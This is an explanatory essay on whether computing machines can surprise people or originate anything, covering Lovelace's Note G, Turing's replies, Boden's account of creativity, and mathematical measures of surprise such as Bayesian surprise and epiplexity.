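# Surprise and originality in computing machines

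## Lovelace's remark and the terms of the question

Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have asked how a machine that follows rules can produce something nobody foresaw, how new its products are, and who deserves the credit for them. Most discussions start from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that a certain calculating machine could not originate anything. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him.

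### The Analytical Engine

Lovelace was referring to the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that the English inventor Charles Babbage first described in 1837 and never built. Babbage's design had a memory for numbers, a separate unit for arithmetic, and a way to repeat a group of steps or switch to others when some condition arose. Its instructions would come on punched cards, an idea Babbage took from the Jacquard loom, which uses cards to control the pattern it weaves. With different cards, the same machine would do a different calculation. Such a set of cards would now be called a program, which is a list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step.

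Babbage had earlier designed a simpler calculator, the Difference Engine, which could only add. Someone had to work out its starting figures by hand before it could extend them into a table. Lovelace pointed out in *Notes by the Translator* that a user of the Analytical Engine needed to know only which operations to perform and in what order. Nobody had to have done the calculation before. She gave the motion of the Moon as a case where this would help. Out of about 295 coefficients in the theory, the astronomers who had calculated them agreed exactly on only 101, and they disagreed on whether fourteen were positive or negative. So Lovelace expected the engine to give people numbers they did not have.

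Babbage lectured on the Analytical Engine in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, then an obscure military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it the next year and added notes, lettered A to G, written in close collaboration with Babbage. The engine was unfinished, so she could study its design but not run it. In 1888 Babbage's son, in a paper called *The Analytical Engine*, was still assuring his audience that someone would complete it one day. Lovelace conceded that only a working engine could show everyone how far its powers went.

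### Three claims in one remark

Lovelace opens Note G by warning that people tend to overrate a new thing and then undervalue it once they find that they expected too much. The engine, she writes, has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with functions and series, but it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Its role is to help people in "making available what we are already acquainted with".

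These sentences make three different claims, though readers often run them together. One is about where results come from (the machine originates nothing), one is about what the machine can do (whatever people know how to order it to do), and one is about foresight (it anticipates no truths).

Lovelace's sentence about orders does not contain the word "only", though most people remember it that way. Margaret Boden, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist, adds the word in square brackets when she quotes the remark. On its own, the sentence describes how much the engine can do, and the limit comes from the sentences around it. In *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) accepts the limit if it means that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but she denies that this settles anything about creativity.

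The word "enables" matters here because a program can make a result possible without the programmer having specified or even imagined it. Boden (2009) observes in *Computer Models of Creativity* that there would be no bugs if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do. She also cites the painter Harold Cohen, whose program AARON makes coloured pictures. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist but AARON a world-class one.

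Lovelace would not have found this strange. At the end of Note F she remarks that people might make up mathematical laws at random, set the engine to work on them, and get results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining. She thought this would seldom be of much use and called it "a kind of philosophical amusement". She therefore already knew that the engine could produce unforeseen results, and she evidently did not think this made it an originator.

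The claim about anticipation is narrower. Anticipating a mathematical truth most naturally means suspecting that it holds before anyone has derived it, as mathematicians do when they make a conjecture. Menabrea had opened his memoir, the *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, by dividing mathematics into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws that matter can carry out, and a part that calls for reasoning. Lovelace put the engine on the mechanical side. But a machine with no foresight can still print a result that surprises its owner, because the owner may not have seen how much followed from the instructions on its cards.

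That leaves origination, which Lovelace does not define. She does accept that the engine could influence science indirectly. To prepare formulas for the machine, mathematicians would have to arrange them in new ways, and this might show them things about their subject that they had missed. The new ideas would then belong to the mathematicians.

In Note A, Lovelace wrote that the engine could act on things other than numbers if someone could express the relations between those things as operations. If the relations between musical notes turned out to be of this kind, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". A composer ordinarily originates things, yet Lovelace denies in Note G that the engine originates anything. She does not discuss this apparent conflict. Perhaps she thought the engine would produce music as it would produce algebra, by following rules and cards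 that people supplied. She compared the engine's algebra to the flowers and leaves that a Jacquard loom weaves.

Lovelace's condition about music was plausible. The composer David Cope wrote a program, Emmy, that composed in the styles of Bach, Chopin and others. Boden recounts that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought traditional AI techniques could not produce music of human quality, but changed his mind after playing some of Emmy's "Chopin" mazurkas. Listening to the music cannot settle whether Emmy, Cope or Chopin should get the credit.

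### Surprise, novelty, originality, origination

Surprise occurs when an observer's expectation fails, so it depends on what that observer knew and believed. The same event can surprise one person and bore another. Something can also surprise an observer without originating anything, as a rainbow may when someone looks up at the right moment.

Novelty is difference from what existed before, and it is easy to produce. Boden gives the example of a sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had produced that sentence before, but any competent speaker of English could have, and it benefits nobody.

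To be original, a new thing must also have value and must not be a mere copy or accident. If a friend proves a new theorem, the theorem is original, but people who know how good she is may not be surprised. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, uses this example and the rainbow in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021) to argue that Turing answered Lovelace's remark about originating with a point about surprise.

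To originate something new is to be its source and so deserve the credit for it. A printing press that runs off the first copy of a great poem produces something original without originating it. Evidence that a machine's output is new and good therefore does not, by itself, refute Lovelace. For origination, Delacroix also requires that the output have some future, for instance because other people take it up.

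### Boden's kinds of creativity

These terms still don't distinguish between kinds of novelty, and Boden's work is the usual source on those differences. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea, which she calls psychological creativity or P-creativity, or new in human history, which is H-creativity. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the image first, but the girl still thought of it herself.

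Boden adds that she might think less of the girl's remark if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had mentioned parts of the image. The same concern applies to machines that learn from human writing, since their training may have supplied parts of what they produce, or even the whole. Claims of historical novelty are uncertain for another reason. They depend on the surviving records, and historians keep finding that somebody else had a famous idea earlier.

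Boden also separates three ways of arriving at a new idea, each with its own sort of surprise.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. For example, William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for his fondness for newts, as a newt. Such combinations surprise people because they are improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby at 100 to 1. But people value a combination only if they can see some link between its parts, so pairing ideas at random is not enough.

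Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space, and its rules, mostly unwritten, fix what is possible within it. She compares the explorer to a driver who turns off the motorway onto a small road that was always on the map but that the driver had never noticed. How much there is to find depends on the size of the space. Players have long since made every possible move in noughts and crosses, but chess has far too many possibilities for that. Boden does not look down on exploration, and writes that even Mozart spent most of his time on it.

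Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Under the old rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé gave up that rule when he proposed that benzene was a ring, and his proposal opened the field of aromatic chemistry. This kind of creativity is surprising because the new idea had seemed impossible.

Boden admits that the line between exploring a space and transforming it is not very firm. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, took the objection further in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* (1994). He pointed out that a programmer can write down the rules of a space as data and then write higher-level rules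 that alter them. Transforming a space is then just generating something one level up. It can also be as easy as deleting one axiom from a mathematical theory. Boden later answered objections of this kind by saying that transformation, unlike exploration, alters some of the initial rules. That is true, but it does not answer Bundy's complaint that a change of rules may be no great achievement.

Bundy also gave an example on the other side, the work of Larry Wos and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, who used an automatic theorem prover to settle open conjectures in mathematics. The program worked largely by brute force, sometimes generating millions of intermediate formulas, and mathematical journals published some of the proofs. By the standard Boden set out in 1994 this was mere novelty, since the axioms and rules of inference had already fixed the space in which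 each proof lay. Yet people call it creative when a human mathematician proves a conjecture that has defeated others, even though that proof lies in the same sort of space. Bundy suggested that a result might count as creative if it came from a little-explored part of a large and complex space, or if the searcher reasoned about its own methods while searching. In the end he doubted that any purely computational definition of creativity would work.

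Boden's later essays partly agree with him, because they count a new idea within an existing style as creative in the exploratory sense. Her three kinds of creativity describe how an idea relates to the rules that held before it. They do not rank ideas by merit or settle the question of credit, which Boden also treats separately. She considers it a scientific question whether a computer could appear to be creative, or appear to recognise creativity, and she answers yes to both. She considers it a philosophical question whether a computer could *really* be creative.

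### Machines that nobody writes line by line

Someone would have had to work out every step on the Analytical Engine's cards. Programmers still write much software this way, but not the most capable AI systems, which are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures the error in its answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

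A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting what comes next, adding that to the text, and predicting again. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a program or a person scores the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

People took this route because they cannot fully state the rules for many tasks, even ones almost anyone can do, such as recognising a friend's face. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how developers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge, and how the result is a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

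Lovelace's claim that a machine can do "whatever we *know how* to order" only partly fits machine learning. A computer that trains a network still does exactly what its program prescribes. But the people who train a language model know only how to order the training, and they do not know how to order most of what the model does.

This leaves two questions. The first is whether machines can be original and, if their outputs are, whether the machines originated them. The second is whether people can trust what they could not foresee. Lovelace granted that the cards might give the engine wrong orders even if its gears never slipped, but she argued that mistakes were much less likely where people had to work out only the operations, and not the numerical results as well. Someone who relies on a trained network does not have the same assurance, because training set its billions of weights and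 nobody worked out its operations one by one.

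## Turing's reply: machines that take their makers by surprise

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In one version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered nine objections to the idea that a machine might do well at this game. He called the sixth "Lady Lovelace's objection", discussed it for about a page, and returned to it in the last section, on learning machines.

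### The dispute with Hartree

Turing took Lovelace's remark from a book by Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computer pioneer. By then the two men had been disagreeing in public for years, a dispute Gonçalves (2021) reconstructs in *Can machines think?*. In November 1946 Hartree wrote to *The Times* to protest against the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that the new machines could "only do precisely what they are instructed to do". On the day his letter appeared, the *Daily Telegraph* carried interviews with both men about a computer that Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Hartree said its operator would always have to do a great deal of thinking, and he associated the fashion for decrying human reason with Nazism. Turing predicted that in perhaps thirty years people would ask the machine questions as easily as they asked each other.

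Turing first replied in a lecture in February 1947. He granted that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, but asked whether computers always had to be used that way. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and thought it could do so by altering its own instructions.

In his 1949 book, *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Hartree repeated that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, and added that he had since found the same point in Lovelace. So he had already made the objection, including the word "only", before he found it in Lovelace. According to Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Hartree seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work.

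Gonçalves also suggests, based on dates, that Hartree pushed Turing towards learning machines. Turing had written about machine intelligence since December 1945, but no surviving text of his mentions learning before the interviews of November 1946. About two weeks after the interviews, he was discussing learning in a letter to the cybernetician Ross Ashby. This timing is consistent with Hartree having provoked him, but also with Turing already having had the idea.

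### Could the Analytical Engine have learned?

Hartree had allowed that Lovelace's remark did not rule out equipment that would "think for itself", or that could acquire a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called whether such equipment was possible a stimulating and exciting question, but "the machines constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to him to have this property.

Turing declared himself "in thorough agreement". He read Hartree, generously, as saying only that Lovelace's evidence did not encourage her to believe in such a property. Hartree wrote of "machines", in the plural, that people had built or planned, which fits the computers of 1946 better than Babbage's unbuilt engine. If he meant those computers, he was denying that the machines he and Turing had argued about could learn, and the two men agreed less than Turing claimed.

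Turing then argued that Babbage's engine might have had the property after all. His argument depends on discrete-state machines, which move in jumps from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table lists which position follows from each position and each setting of the lever, and anyone who has the table can work out what the wheel will do. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can also do this, and can imitate any discrete-state machine from its table. Turing therefore called digital computers universal.

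Turing argued that if some discrete-state machine can learn, then the Analytical Engine "in a sense" could too, because it was a universal computer and could have imitated that machine with a suitable program and enough storage and speed. He doubted that this argument had occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, and said they had no obligation to claim everything they could have claimed.

The argument shows only that if one discrete-state machine can learn, then a computer of Babbage's general type can too, apart from practical limits. (Turing reckoned that Babbage's engine would have been about 100 times slower than the computer at Manchester, where he worked.) That is enough to answer anyone who treats Lovelace's remark as a permanent limit on all computers. The qualifier "in a sense" is easy to accept for learning, because a machine that reproduces every change experience makes in a learner's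 behaviour seems to lack little. It is harder to accept for origination, which depends on who deserves the credit as well as on how the machine behaves.

### From "really new" to "by surprise"

Turing next took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". He answered with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun. He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown from a "seed planted in him by teaching", or come from applying well-known principles.

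This is a fair question to put to someone who thinks a machine cannot be original because it was taught, since the same reasoning would disqualify every mathematician. But the question gives no reason to believe that a machine has ever done anything new. One could also accept the comparison and conclude that people originate less than they suppose. Pupils also differ in how much they add to what they were taught. A teacher who dictates an essay has a better claim to it than one who taught its author to read. Turing himself said only that the proverb would parry the objection "for a moment".

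Turing thought the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise" was a better objection, because he could answer it directly. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. This was largely because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurried and slipshod way. He might assume, for example, that the voltage at one point was the same as at another. He was often wrong, and the result surprised him because he had forgotten the assumption by the time he finished the experiment. He admitted that this left him open to lectures on his "vicious ways", but said it was no reason to doubt that machines surprised him.

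There is no reason to doubt that machines surprised Turing, and this refutes the claim that machines never surprise anyone. But these surprises are very ordinary. A radio can surprise a careless engineer in the same way, and nobody would say that the radio had originated anything. Delacroix's objection applies here too, since Lovelace's remark was not about surprise.

Turing expected his critic to reply that such surprises come from a "creative mental act" by the person who is surprised, and that the machine deserves no credit for them. He answered first that this leads back to the argument from consciousness, which he considered closed. He had taken that argument from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing had replied that, on the most extreme form of this view,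 nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people usually settle for the polite convention that everyone does. He also answered that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative mental act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else".

Turing is right that every surprise requires something from the observer, but his mention of a book helps the critic. A reader who finds a surprising idea in a book credits its author, not the paper it is printed on. The critic can therefore accept Turing's point and still ask whether there was also a creative act at the source. When a person says something surprising, there often was. When a machine does, the two sides disagree about whether there was such an act, and the observer may feel the same surprise either way.

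Turing's explanation of why people make the objection is stronger than his testimony that machines surprised him. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise them assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it is presented with the fact. He considered this assumption useful in many circumstances but false, and thought philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone to it.

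A puzzle later in the paper illustrates this well, although Turing uses it to discuss random search. He asks for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The description determines the answer, but most readers will have to try some numbers before they find 81. Similarly, a program and its input can determine an output that the programmer did not foresee.

So we do not necessarily know what a machine will do just because it follows our rules. Lovelace had not claimed that we do, as her example of the Moon shows. Turing added that people who make the false assumption also come to see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". Working out consequences clearly has some virtue, but an output can be unforeseen and useful without being original. A machine that prints 81, for example, has done routine arithmetic, even if nobody in the room knew the answer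 beforehand.

### Ideas injected into a machine

Turing began the section on learning machines by admitting that he had no very convincing arguments for his side. He offered two analogies, which he called "recitations tending to produce belief". The first was about Lovelace. One could say that a man "injects" an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. An atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, behaves this way when it is small. A neutron entering from outside sets others free, but on average each one produces less than one successor, so the disturbance dies away. If the pile is large enough, each produces more than one on average, and the disturbance may grow until it destroys the pile.

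Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were "super-critical" and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him definitely sub-critical. He asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine, but left the question open.

Turing did not spell out the simple mathematics behind the analogy. If each idea leads on average to *r* more, one injected idea leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas, counting the first. When *r* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 ideas if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. So even if a person supplies the first idea, as Lovelace's objection assumes, the number of ideas that follow depends on the machine.

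But the analogy is only about the number of ideas, not their quality. The Argonne theorem prover was super-critical in this sense because it generated millions of intermediate formulas, though few of them would have interested a mathematician.

Turing's other analogy compared the mind to an onion. Each time people explain some operation of the mind in mechanical terms, they strip it off as only a skin around the real mind. He asked whether they would ever reach the real mind this way, or only a last skin with nothing in it. He plainly favoured the second answer, but he said himself that the analogy was no argument for it.

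### The ignorant teacher

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate, sixty people working for fifty years might write a program that played the imitation game well, if they threw nothing away. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program like the mind of a child and then educate it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led up to it, and a punishment would make it less likely to do so. He pointed out that these definitions did not assume that the machine had feelings. He had taught one such "child-machine" a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

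Turing saw that a learning machine might seem paradoxical. If a machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, how can learning change them? He answered that those rules stay the same, and that learning changes other rules, which are of a "less pretentious kind" and hold only for a while. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it can stay the same while Congress changes the laws under it. In a modern neural network, the training program corresponds to the Constitution and the weights to the laws.

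Turing's most important point for Lovelace's objection was that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary calculation, by contrast, people try to keep a clear mental picture of the computer's state at each moment, and manage this only with a struggle. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

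Turing noted in a footnote that the word "only" was not Lovelace's. He was partly correcting himself, because a few pages earlier he had summed up her objection as "the machine can only do what we tell it to do". That wording is much closer to Hartree's letter to *The Times* than to anything in Note G.

Turing's example of the ignorant teacher answers Lovelace's objection better than his example of the wrong voltage. His surprise at the voltage came from carelessness, and he could have avoided it by doing the calculation properly. But even the most careful teacher may not know how the pupil works, because nobody wrote the rules the pupil now follows. Turing had allowed for this near the start of his paper. He wanted his definition of a machine to include those that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method.

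A person can predict what a machine will do without knowing what goes on inside it, just as a parent can predict that a child will refuse spinach without knowing any neuroscience. Turing says the teacher can predict the machine's behaviour to some extent, but does not say how much. He had also put a small program on the Manchester computer and defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones.

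Turing also did not think that unforeseen behaviour was enough for intelligence. He wrote that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something senseless or apparently random. He thought intelligent behaviour departed slightly from the complete discipline of calculation, but not enough to produce random behaviour or pointless loops. The drawback is that results are not certain when they depend on what a machine has learned. *The New Machine*, a study of a report Turing wrote in 1948, identifies the same choice as central to his thinking, between a perfectly disciplined machine and one that has some initiative but risks making mistakes.

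### The 1951 criterion

In his radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) came close to stating when a machine would count as having originated something, which his 1950 paper does not do. The BBC broadcast the talk on 15 May 1951, in a series that also included Hartree. Turing imagined giving a machine a program that resulted in its "doing something interesting which we had not anticipated". In that case, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than claim that the behaviour was implicit in the program and that the originality therefore lay entirely with us.

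The word "interesting" improves on the earlier reply because it excludes surprises like the wrong voltage. It also brings Turing closer to the ordinary idea of originality, which requires value as well as novelty. But he did not explain what makes a result interesting, and accidents can meet his criterion. His 1950 paper describes computers with a random element, which do the equivalent of throwing a die. If such a computer strung musical notes together at random for long enough, it might print a good tune. The tune would be interesting and nobody would have anticipated it, but the machine would have done nothing to make it good.

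Another of Turing's talks from that year suggests why he cared about anticipation. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, warned that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it automatically built itself up into a form the teacher had intended. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. On this view, a result the programmers did not foresee weakens their claim to the credit, because they did not deliberately put it there. The credit does not necessarily go to the machine, however. It might belong to the people whose work the machine learned from or, as with the random tune, to nobody.

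Turing may also have seen nothing wrong with a criterion that depends on the observer. In his 1948 report he had written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. Proudfoot, in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, uses such statements to argue that Turing took intelligence to depend on how observers respond. This fits the 1951 talk well, but it oddly implies that someone who learned to anticipate everything a machine did would have to say that it no longer originated anything, though it worked exactly as before. People do not treat each other this way, since they still credit a composer with her next piece even if her friends can guess how it will go.

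Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing as an answer to Lovelace, not to the "mathematical objection", which starts from proofs in logic that any given machine must fail on some questions. A machine satisfies what Abramson calls the epistemic-limitation condition if it performs "in ways unforeseen by its creator", or by someone with the same resources. He writes "creator" where some earlier authors had "designer" because a designer usually has some behaviour in mind and a creator may not. His example is God's creation of free human beings in Genesis. The example is curious because many theologians have held that God foresaw everything those human beings would do. If they are right, people can originate things that their creator foresaw.

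The mention of resources excludes the careless engineer's surprise, since someone with Turing's circuit and more patience could have worked out the voltage. Learning machines are a harder case. The creator has the program and could keep a record of every lesson. By Turing's own account of digital computers, the program and the lessons determine what the machine will do next, unless it has a random element, so anyone who had both could calculate its next reply given unlimited time. Whether a learning machine meets Abramson's condition therefore depends on how much time and computing power its creator is assumed to have.

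## How surprise is defined and measured

Turing's 1951 criterion for origination depends partly on whether the programmers anticipated what the machine did. But some events are much more surprising than others, and scientists who study attention and learning have tried to measure how surprising an event is. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions. One measures how improbable an event was, and another measures how much the event changed the observer's beliefs.

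### Two measures and a coin

The surprisal of an event, measured in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that an observer or a model assigned to the event beforehand. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. An event certain to happen has a surprisal of zero.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi defined Bayesian surprise in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. Their observer begins with several hypotheses and gives each one a probability, called the prior. When data arrive, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The new probabilities are the posterior. Bayesian surprise measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

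Bayesian surprise = Σ P(*M*|*D*) × log₂ [ P(*M*|*D*) / P(*M*) ]

Here P(*M*) is the prior probability of hypothesis *M*, P(*M*|*D*) is its probability after the data *D*, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The quantity is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the data change none of the probabilities. Itti and Baldi proposed a unit called the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a hypothesis.

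Suppose an observer is 99 per cent sure that a coin is fair and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has two heads. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin would always do this, and a fair one would do it with probability 1/1,024, so the observer's probability for the result was 0.99/1,024 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which is a surprisal of about 6.5 bits. The observer's probability that the coin has two heads rises from 0.01 to 0.91, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 5.6 bits.

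Now suppose the tosses had come out in a mixed order, such as HTTHTHHTHT. Only the fair coin can produce this sequence, and the observer's probability for it was 0.99/1,024, or about 0.001.

| Result of ten tosses | Prior probability of the result | Surprisal | Probability of two heads afterwards | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 0.011 | 6.5 bits | 0.91 | 5.6 bits |
| One particular mixed sequence | 0.001 | 10 bits | 0 | 0.01 bits |

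The mixed sequence was about eleven times less probable than ten heads, but it barely changed the observer's belief, from near-certainty that the coin was fair to certainty.

Surprisal also depends on how finely one describes the event. If the observer had noted only that there was at least one tail, the surprisal would have been about 0.02 bits instead of 10. The Bayesian surprise would still have been 0.01, because one tail is enough to rule out the two-headed coin.

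*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* describes surprisal as the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the observer has updated. For ten heads, the 6.5 bits of surprisal consist of 5.6 bits of Bayesian surprise and 0.9 bits of remaining uncertainty. For the mixed sequence, nearly all of the 10 bits are remaining uncertainty, since even someone who knew that the coin was fair could not have predicted the order of heads and tails.

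### Why noise is dull

A television showing only static is the same case on a larger scale. Every frame of random dots is extremely improbable, so surprisal stays high throughout. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the snow-screen paradox. Bayesian surprise is high only at first, when viewers discover that they are watching static, and soon fades.

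Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. They recorded the eye movements of eight people who watched video clips of street scenes, games and television, totalling just over 25 minutes, and calculated how surprising each part of the picture was. About 72 per cent of gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average, rising to 84 per cent where all four people watching a clip looked at the same spot. Bayesian surprise did better than the five other measures they tried, and scored 60 per cent higher than one based on the local randomness of the image. However, their program calculated surprise only from features such as colour, edges and motion in small patches of the picture. The result supports the formula as an account of what catches the eye, but does not test whether it also describes surprise at a theorem.

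Itti and Baldi call their definition the only consistent one, which is too strong. *Novelty or Surprise?* doubts that it is the only Bayesian account of surprise, or the best. Even the direction of the divergence can be chosen differently. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure it from the prior to the posterior. For the coin, this gives 3.4 bits for ten heads and infinity for the mixed sequence, because the observer had given a probability of 1 per cent to a hypothesis that the mixed sequence ruled out. Few people would call it infinitely surprising to rule out something they already thought 99 per cent unlikely, so Itti and Baldi's direction seems better here.

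### Surprise and the speed of learning

An observer who has seen a lot of data is slow to change their beliefs. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls such an observer "stubborn" and warns that Bayesian surprise can then miss rare but meaningful anomalies. If the coin in the example gave a second run of ten heads, the Bayesian surprise would be only about 0.13 bits, which is reasonable as long as nobody could have swapped the coin.

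If somebody may have swapped it, the observer needs to know when to discard old beliefs. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a rule for this from earlier work by Liakoni and colleagues. The observer takes the probability of the new observation under the beliefs held at the very start, and divides it by the probability under current beliefs. A high ratio, *S*, suggests that the world has changed. The new belief is then a mixture of the old beliefs, updated as usual, and a fresh start. The fresh start gets the weight

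γ = *mS* / (1 + *mS*), with *m* = *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of a change at any one step. If *p* is 1 per cent and the observation fits both sets of beliefs equally well, the fresh start gets a weight of 1 per cent. If the observation is 100 times more probable on the original beliefs, it gets about half.

Faraji and colleagues added the observer's confidence, reasoning that a failed expectation should be more surprising to someone who was sure of it. Their measure compares what the observer believed with what someone with no prior opinion would conclude from the new observation alone. For ten heads, it gives about 9.8 bits for the observer who was 99 per cent sure the coin was fair, and about 4 bits for one who had thought the two coins equally likely.

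Bayesian surprise measures how much an observer learned from an event. In these later models, surprise also helps determine how much the observer should learn. A surprising enough result can justify giving up an established view without waiting for more contrary evidence.

### Compression progress

Bits measure improbability and also the length of a description. An efficient code gives short labels to probable events, so an observer who predicts data well can also describe them briefly. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this link in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) to explain why people find some things interesting. On his account, interest is the rate at which an observer learns to describe the data more briefly.

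On this account, static is boring because its description never gets any shorter, and a blank screen is boring because its description was short from the start. Something interests an observer only while it contains a regularity that the observer has not yet fully grasped, so the same piece of jazz may be chaotic to one listener, absorbing to another and stale to a third.

Schmidhuber counts Bayesian surprise as one measure of this progress, since a shift in beliefs translates into a number of saved bits. But he points out that simple probabilistic methods miss some regularities. The binary digits of π look random to anyone who only counts zeros and ones, yet a short program can generate them. Someone who discovered that program from a page of the digits could store it in their place and save almost the whole page. To find such regularities, a learner has to search among programs rather than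 just adjust the odds of a few listed hypotheses.

Compression progress allows for surprise at something that was fixed all along. Bayesian surprise, at least in its textbook form, rules this out because it assumes that the observer knows exactly what each hypothesis implies, an assumption about minds that Turing had already rejected.

### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure structure for learners with limited computing power. One of their puzzles is AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games by learning only from games against itself. Its learning method and the rules of the games are both short to write down, so classical theories of information imply that it learned almost nothing, even though training filled a large network with useful weights. Finzi and colleagues attribute this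 conclusion to the theories' assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out from the rules everything that AlphaZero learned.

A learner can describe data in two parts, a model and whatever the model fails to predict. *Epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of information in the model that makes the whole description shortest, among those the learner has enough computing power to run. The amount of information in the unpredictable remainder is called time-bounded entropy. A picture of an animal has plenty of structure to learn, but shuffling its pixels at random makes almost all of its information unpredictable.

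Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity from a training run. A network's loss, which for a language model is its average surprisal at the next piece of text, falls as the network learns and then levels off. Researchers add up how far the loss was above its final level for each piece of text. If it averaged 1 bit above that level over a million pieces, the estimate is a million bits. If the loss never falls, the estimate is zero, even if the loss is high.

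The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how a learner with limited computing power can find more structure than the rules contain. A few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, and shapes appear that travel across the grid and interact in predictable ways. A learner with unlimited computing power could just run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn the kinds of shape and how each behaves, even though shapes are not part of the rules.

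This structure depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a risk model that can learn a lot from the results of a deterministic simulator of financial crises. If the model also gets the simulator's code, the measured structure in the results can collapse. A programmer might likewise learn little from an output that teaches everyone else a good deal. But someone who knows the rules of the Game of Life and has no time to run them can still learn from the shapes they produce.

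Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, goes further and treats learnability as a mark of creativity. One program, the Creator, generates an image, and a second, the Appraiser, spends a few training steps learning to reproduce it. The Creator then adjusts the image to increase the drop in the Appraiser's error. In a test with an Appraiser trained on handwritten digits, Greek and Korean characters scored higher than digits blended with noise, even when both were equally unfamiliar to the Appraiser at first. Pure noise scored almost zero.

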